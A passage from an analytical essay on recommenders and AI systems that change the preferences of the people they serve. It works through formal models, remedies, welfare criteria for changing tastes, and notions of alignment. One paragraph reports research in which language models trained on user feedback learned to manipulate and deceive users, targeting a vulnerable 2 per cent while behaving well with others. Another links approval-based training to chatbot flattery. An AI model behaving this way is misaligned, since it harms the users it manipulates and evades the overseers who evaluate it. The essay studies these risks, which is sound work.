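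where $v$ lists each item's share of her past choices and $f_i(v)$ is how appealing that history makes item $i$. The recommender controls her option set but can't force a choice, and at the start it doesn't know how her history affects her tastes.

To learn that, the recommender has to see how she chooses after different histories, and a long history is slow to change. If thrillers make up 10 of her first 100 choices, she must pick another 125 in a row to bring their share to 60 per cent. If they make up 100 of her first 1,000, she must pick another 1,250. Agarwal and Brown prove that if the recommender must observe her choices after many widely different histories, the time it needs can grow exponentially. It can learn fast enough only if her behaviour when her history is close to an even mixture of items predicts her behaviour after all other histories.

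Even a recommender with an exact model of a user's tastes can't always match the best fixed strategy for choosing menus. Some strategies become profitable only late and require an irreversible early commitment, before it is clear which items will be profitable. In the long run, though, the recommender can do nearly as well as the best mixture of choices that it could bring about regardless of what the user chose before. Its average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds.

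If she gives every item at least a certain minimum chance, these achievable mixtures include, at least approximately, all the sufficiently varied ones. Agarwal and Brown take this as an argument for varied recommendations, since a recommender that keeps people out of "rabbit holes" can guarantee good results. The guarantee doesn't extend to the highest profit, though, and a particular service might still earn more from a rabbit hole.

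Much of this protection disappears in their sequel, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), where people give more weight to recent choices and an item's appeal grows roughly in line with how familiar it is. The recommender can then steer a person towards almost any mixture of items.

Suppose each menu has two titles from a large catalogue, and a title's appeal to a viewer is 0.02 plus 0.98 times its share of her recent viewing. If her tastes were fixed and she liked everything equally, a title that appeared on every menu would get half her choices. Because her tastes adapt, the service can get her to choose one title about 98 per cent of the time by always pairing it with whatever she has watched least. She chose freely from two options every time, and an economist who inferred her preferences from those choices would conclude that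 she strongly prefers that title.

Without some such link between familiarity and liking, steering can be very hard. The sequel proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can, for every possible kind of taste, find even approximately the most profitable self-sustaining mixture. This holds even if the method is given a complete description of how the person's tastes work. So how far a service could steer someone depends on facts about people that these theorems assume.

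### What each remedy gives up

A short horizon is the simplest remedy, but the company gives up all the later viewing that a recommendation might bring, including harmless gains such as the loyalty of a viewer who discovers a series she loves. Krueger and colleagues found that selection between versions can also bring the incentive back. They tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

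Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but give no credit for gains made by changing the user. Their method scores a recommendation $a$ by

$$U\big(a,\ Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the person's tastes would have developed after a default recommendation $\bar a$. In the ten-evening example, take comedies as the default, so her chance of watching a reality show stays at 30 per cent. Ten reality shows then count for 3.0 instead of 6.5, and the recommender picks comedies. If her friends later get her interested in reality shows, the recommender can start from her new taste and offer them.

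Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to get an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the robot could push that person into a river. A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning does so, while one trained by their method takes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the second robot uses the short path.

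In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Their interests still changed, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations altered their interests somewhat. The method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The company also needs a believable simulation of how people's tastes would have developed, since experiments alone generally can't show this over several steps.

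| Remedy | What the company gives up | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | All later gains, including harmless ones | Side effects, and a return of the incentive through selection |
| No credit for changing the user | Gains from any change in taste, even a welcome one | Side effects |
| Penalty for shifts | Engagement, almost 30 per cent in one simulation | Changes that the baseline wrongly counts as natural |

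Of the three remedies, only the penalty acts directly on side effects, but it requires the most resources. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible goals for a system that can change people's preferences, and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For a recommender, I would start with the second remedy because it leaves the service free to plan ahead in other ways, and I would add tests for side effects.

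### Beyond simulated users

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. The conditions for it exist because, they report, YouTube, Meta and others had worked on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, which improved performance considerably.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a test on Facebook users who had seen many videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules. On average over a week, these videos had made up more than a quarter of what each person saw. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook cut the videos' scores to a tenth of their usual value, while a group of the same size got the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

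So the recommender had been showing these people more of this material than was good even for engagement. The result fits the theory of amplification, but the recommender could also have misjudged tastes that weren't changing. The test measured what people saw and how they responded, not whether they had come to like such videos more.

The same incentive can arise in AI assistants trained on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

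If a recommender did the same, an experiment on the average viewer could easily miss it. Suppose it raised liking for a genre by one star among 2 per cent of subscribers and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by only 0.02 stars, and the four-step study in the previous section would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the change, instead of 1,570.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation in which the supply also changes, because creators' views move towards those of their audiences. Recommending whatever best matched each user's opinions led the creators to cluster. Taking more of each user's social network into account reduced the clustering, but users were less satisfied.

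A company that already uses a long-term recommender could adapt the four-step study to test whether the recommender changes real tastes. It would randomly assign subscribers to that recommender or a short-term one for a year, then ask both groups to rate unfamiliar programmes. If the groups' ratings differed, the longer horizon would have changed what people like. The test would miss any change in taste caused by commissioning, because both groups would have had the same catalogue.

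## Which tastes count when tastes change?

Even if a service could predict exactly how its programmes would change people's tastes, it would still have to decide which tastes to serve. Nora, an invented viewer in much the same position as Ruth, values a year of new dramas at 1.0 and a year of new reality shows at 0.4. If her service makes only dramas, her tastes stay as they are. If it makes only reality shows, after one year she values dramas at 0.5 and reality shows at 1.3, and she keeps those tastes. The service has to pick one genre for the next four years.

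| Tastes used to judge | Four years of drama | Four years of reality shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's tastes at the start | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Her tastes at the time | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| The tastes that reality shows produce | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The 4.3 is 0.4 for the first year plus 1.3 for each of the other three. The service could pick either genre and truthfully say that it was serving Nora's preferences. The result also depends on the time span. Judged by her tastes at the time, drama scores higher over two years, 2.0 to 1.7, and the genres tie over three.

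These totals are valid only if a value of 1.0 today and a value of 1.3 next year are on the same scale. Nora's choices can't confirm this, because they show only that she prefers dramas now and reality shows later. Suppose a year of reality shows left her half as pleased with everything, so that the later values were 0.25 and 0.65. She would still pick reality shows every evening, so her viewing log would look the same. But by her tastes at the time, the four years would be worth only 2.35. Judging both plans by a single set of tastes avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the set.

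### A measuring rod that changes length

Economists have discussed which tastes should count when tastes change at least since Harsanyi published *Welfare economics of variable tastes* in 1953. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker wrote that judging an economy by preferences it changes is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg compares the problem to a disagreement between two people, except that both sides are the same person at different times.

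Von Weizsäcker first proposed a solution in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971). It doesn't require comparing Nora's enjoyment at different times. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) gives the fullest version. It defines an improvement sequence as a series of changes, each of which the person prefers to staying put, given the tastes she has just before it. If such a sequence leads from dramas to reality shows and none leads back, reality shows count as better for Nora in the long run.

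This criterion needs tastes to behave in certain ways. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, assumes that if prices and income stay the same, a person's purchases settle into one pattern, whatever her tastes were at the start. He also assumes that a series of improvements never leads back to where it began, since it would be odd to call that progress. With some more technical assumptions, he proves that there is then a fixed ranking $V$ such that

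$$V(y) > V(x) \iff \text{an improvement path leads from } x \text{ to } y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are combinations of goods. $V$ looks like an ordinary utility function, but it describes where a person could get to by steps she would accept, not how much she enjoys anything.

Improvement paths are unlikely to lead back to where they started if people come to favour whatever they have. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "adaptive", using the word more broadly than Elster does. His condition is that someone who prefers $y$ to $x$ while used to $x$ must still prefer $y$ once she is used to $y$. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. But people tire of genres, and someone who tires of whatever she has could end up back where she started.

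Even adaptive preferences can circle. Suppose a viewer used to dramas wants reality shows, a viewer used to reality shows wants baking shows, and a viewer used to baking shows wants dramas. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with this structure and rules it out by assuming, among other things, that people can have any mixture of goods and always want more. His 1971 proof that a long-run ranking exists covered only two goods, and Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gives a counterexample to his conjecture that one exists more generally. The 2005 proof covers any number of goods, but it assumes that improvement paths never circle.

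To apply the criterion to Nora, suppose the service can mix the two genres and her tastes shift in proportion to the share of reality shows she has recently watched. While that share is below 43 per cent, she would refuse to swap any drama for a reality show. The service could still win her over by adding reality shows faster than it removed dramas. If it moved in small enough steps, it would need about 16 per cent more programmes than it started with by the time the share reached 43 per cent. It could then cut back to about 93 per cent of the original number, all of them reality shows, without having made any change Nora would have refused. To bring her back to dramas alone in the same way, it would have to finish with about 8 per cent more programmes than it had when she watched only reality shows.

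By the long-run criterion, four years of reality shows are better for Nora than four years of drama, even though she would refuse a direct swap on the first day. She would also refuse to swap back a year later. Von Weizsäcker discusses people who are stuck this way at the worse of two resting points because their budget is fixed. He adds that a supplier might profit from advertising that pushes customers towards the worse one, and that this could justify government intervention, though he thinks it unlikely for harmless products. By his test, a campaign that turned reality fans into drama fans like Nora would be more suspect than one that did the opposite.

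He is also enthusiastic about "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would reject beforehand and approve of afterwards. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. A commissioner who makes reality shows for drama fans could claim to be doing the same.

Vanberg doubts the theory's assumption that people always prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are. The assumption is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone taking up smoking, who might also prefer each step to the last. Vanberg also objects that if the end of the series is "truly" better, an official could impose it at once on someone who doesn't want it. And if what matters is that people are free to choose for themselves, nobody needs a single ranking of the outcomes.

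I find the point about freedom convincing in Nora's case. A service that drops its dramas overnight never offers her the small steps. She would have accepted those steps, but that doesn't mean she agreed to losing the dramas all at once.

### Judging a life while leading it

Philosophers have considered the same problem for larger choices. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone thinking of getting married who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Bykvist concludes that your feelings about a life count only if you have them while leading it.

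On the simplest reading, this favours judging each of Nora's four years by the tastes she has in that year. Her present distaste for reality shows counts in the first year, when she has to watch them despite it, but not in the other three. Likewise, if she became a fan of reality shows who looked down on dramas, that attitude would not count in judging the life in which she never became a fan. This method is attractive because it judges each plan by the tastes of the person who has to live with it. But it also depends more than the other methods on comparing strengths of feeling across different tastes. If Nora's later value for reality shows were 1.1 instead of 1.3, drama would win by 4.0 to 3.7.

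Bykvist raises a deeper difficulty in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Two plausible ideas, that our preferences determine what is *better* for us and that our desires determine what is *good* for us, may be incoherent together. Suppose a viewer with a drama service likes her dramas but would like reality shows more. With a reality service, she would become so hard to please that she disliked reality shows, though she would dislike dramas more. She prefers reality shows in both lives, so the life with them seems to be better for her. But the drama life contains something she wants and the reality life contains something she doesn't, so the better life would be bad for her and the worse life would be good for her.

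In 2019, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed giving every self a say. As Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe it, a rational choice uses a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. One simple way to apply this is to let Nora's self in each year score the whole four-year plan. If the service makes dramas, all four selves give the plan 4.0. If it makes reality shows, her first-year self gives it 1.6 and the other three give it 5.2, so with equal weights the average is

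$$\frac{1.6 + 3 \times 5.2}{4} = 4.3$$

Reality shows win. But if we also count her self from the year before, with the same weight, their average falls to 3.76 and drama wins. Pettigrew's proposal is fairer than relying on tastes at a single moment, but the result depends on how many past years we count and how much weight we give them. The scores also still have to be on one scale.

### Rewards that a system can change

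*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* puts these choices into the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning, the reward function, which scores each step, stays fixed. The paper lets it change:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is the system's action and $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state and, as in Kanwal and Tran's model, covers changes in the person as well as the world. $R_\theta$ is the reward as someone in state of mind $\theta$ would judge it, and the same step might get a different score under a different $\theta$. If no strategy is best when judged from every state of mind the person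 could reach, the paper calls the problem normatively ambiguous.

Its main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he scores this at −100 and would want the system never to do it, even if he later became a believer. Once he is a believer, he scores it at 100 each time and would want the system to continue even if he stopped believing. A system that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later scores then outweigh the first.

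The numbers don't show whether the influence was legitimate, and the paper points out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. In Nora's case, if we kept the numbers but called the reality shows "opera", many people would think the service had done her a favour.

The paper compares eight goals, which it calls notions of alignment. Each is a rule for deciding whose judgement the system should maximise. The table applies them to Nora, assuming that the service must choose between the two four-year plans and that she would have kept watching dramas if it had done nothing.

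| Notion | What it uses to judge a plan | Nora gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Tastes at the time | Reality shows | Rewards the system for changing people |
| Final reward | Tastes at the end | Reality shows | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Tastes at the start | Drama | Can lock people into old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Tastes as they would have developed without the system | Drama | Can't help people improve on that development |
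| Constrained real-time reward | Tastes at the time, if the plan leaves their development unchanged | Drama | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Drama | Allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that somebody considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All reachable tastes | Drama | Often allows only doing nothing |

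Several of the rules that give Nora drama can cause unwanted influence in other cases. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will encourage him, and will keep encouraging him after he becomes a poet and hates it. It has changed his preferences by serving his original ones. Judging by "natural" shifts or by a privileged set of tastes can produce the same outcome.

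Final reward gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because the system can make up for anything it does by winning the person over before the end. The paper compares this rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, and suggests that the similarity may help explain why chatbots flatter.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that a strategy $\pi$ be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person might have:

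$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Among the strategies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative scores higher by some tastes without scoring lower by others. Replacing Nora's dramas with reality shows fails because her initial tastes count against it. Adding reality shows and keeping all the dramas would pass, even if it changed her tastes, because she gives both genres a positive value throughout. The rule therefore permits influence when nobody, at any stage, would have reason to object. Most commissioning decisions can't meet that standard because the budget is fixed.

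The paper assumes that the system already knows how people's tastes work, so uncertainty about them doesn't cause the difficulty. It also has no direct way to include what Nora thinks about having her tastes changed, which tests of endorsement rely on. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a complete theory of how to do it.

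### When the surroundings change too

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider people whose surroundings are changing while they use a personal AI assistant. $V$ stands for the user's values and $M$ for the assistant's model of them. $E$ is the set of values that would serve the user best in present conditions. In the version with one user,

$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M)$$

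where a dot means the rate of change. The user learns from experience at rate $w$, which moves her values towards $E$. The assistant updates its model at rate $\lambda$, but it also pulls her towards that model with strength $\alpha$. Because the model reflects what she used to value, the pull holds her back. If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, she ends up behind it by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

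With the default settings from their simulations ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1, $w$ at 0.05 and $v$ at 0.002), she would be 0.04 behind without the assistant's pull and 0.08 behind with it. The gap between her values and the assistant's model is only 0.02, and a stronger pull doesn't widen it. Because the assistant nearly agrees with her, she keeps trusting it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They suggest weakening the assistant's pull when the user is far from $E$ and updating its model faster. In their simulation, weakening the pull alone left the model out of date, and the outdated model later pulled the user part of the way back.

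They say they make no ethical claims, but they measure success on the assumption that people do better as their values get closer to $E$. That may be reasonable for norms that help people cooperate, but in entertainment no outside fact determines how much Nora ought to like reality shows. If we took $E$ to be the catalogue, Nora would count as badly adapted for missing the dramas her service had dropped, and losing her taste for them through sour grapes would count as progress.

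A later version of the model is closer to Nora's situation because $E$ also moves towards the average of everyone's values, at rate $\kappa$. Society then changes at the speed

$$\frac{v}{1+\dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

where $v$ is now the speed that outside forces alone would produce. If $\kappa$ equals $w$, society moves at half that speed without the assistants' pull, and at a third of it when $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$. People held to their old values slow down their institutions, which then give them less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

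Something similar could happen if a recommender kept viewers close to their past tastes while commissioners followed the average viewer. New kinds of programme from other countries or rival services would then take longer to affect the catalogue. But the model represents people's surroundings as a single point that they move towards, whereas a catalogue is a set of things to choose from.

### When the catalogue changes as well

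The four-year totals count only what Nora watches. If she watches reality shows for all four years, the totals are the same whether the service stopped making dramas or went on making them but kept steering her towards reality shows. This is true whichever set of tastes is used to calculate the totals.

The difference appears if her old tastes might come back. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of this in each of the last three years, and that she would then watch dramas if there were any. By her tastes at the time, the expected totals are:

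$$\text{dramas still available:}\quad 0.4 + 3\,(0.75\times 1.3 + 0.25\times 1.0) \approx 4.1$$

$$\text{no dramas:}\quad 0.4 + 3\,(0.75\times 1.3 + 0.25\times 0.4) \approx 3.6$$

Four years of drama would still be worth 4.0, so steering Nora towards reality shows now looks slightly better than leaving her alone if the dramas remain, and clearly worse if they don't. The difference between the two cases is the value of flexibility that Kreps described. But her old tastes are less likely to return if she never comes across a new drama, so the 25 per cent is not fixed.

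None of the rules handles this well:

- **Initial tastes** give no guidance on kinds of programme that nobody had thought of at the start.
- **Tastes at the time**, and Bykvist's rule about the life you are leading, register the loss of dramas only if Nora would still choose them or minds that they are gone. Someone who has adapted completely loses nothing.
- **Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD** all need to know what would happen if the system did nothing. A company can switch off a recommender, but a commissioner who does nothing makes no new programmes at all. If "doing nothing" means repeating last year's mix, ParetoUD protects whichever genre came first. It would stop the service from replacing dramas in the first year, and a year later it would stop the service from bringing them back at the expense of reality shows.
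- **Von Weizsäcker's criterion** copes best with a changing catalogue, because it compares whole combinations of goods. But a service with a fixed budget may be unable to pay for the extra programmes that would make each step acceptable to Nora.

The rules disagree about Nora because each genre scores higher by one set of her tastes and lower by the other. Suppose the service could also make nature documentaries, which leave her tastes unchanged. She would value them at 1.1 now and at 1.4 after a year of reality shows. Four years of documentaries would be worth 4.4 by her initial tastes and by her tastes at the time, and 5.6 by the tastes that reality shows produce. Documentaries score higher than both other genres in every row of the first table, so the service could say it was serving her preferences without specifying which ones. But it would have to make some documentaries to find that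 out, and a forecast based on what she has watched so far might never lead it to do so.
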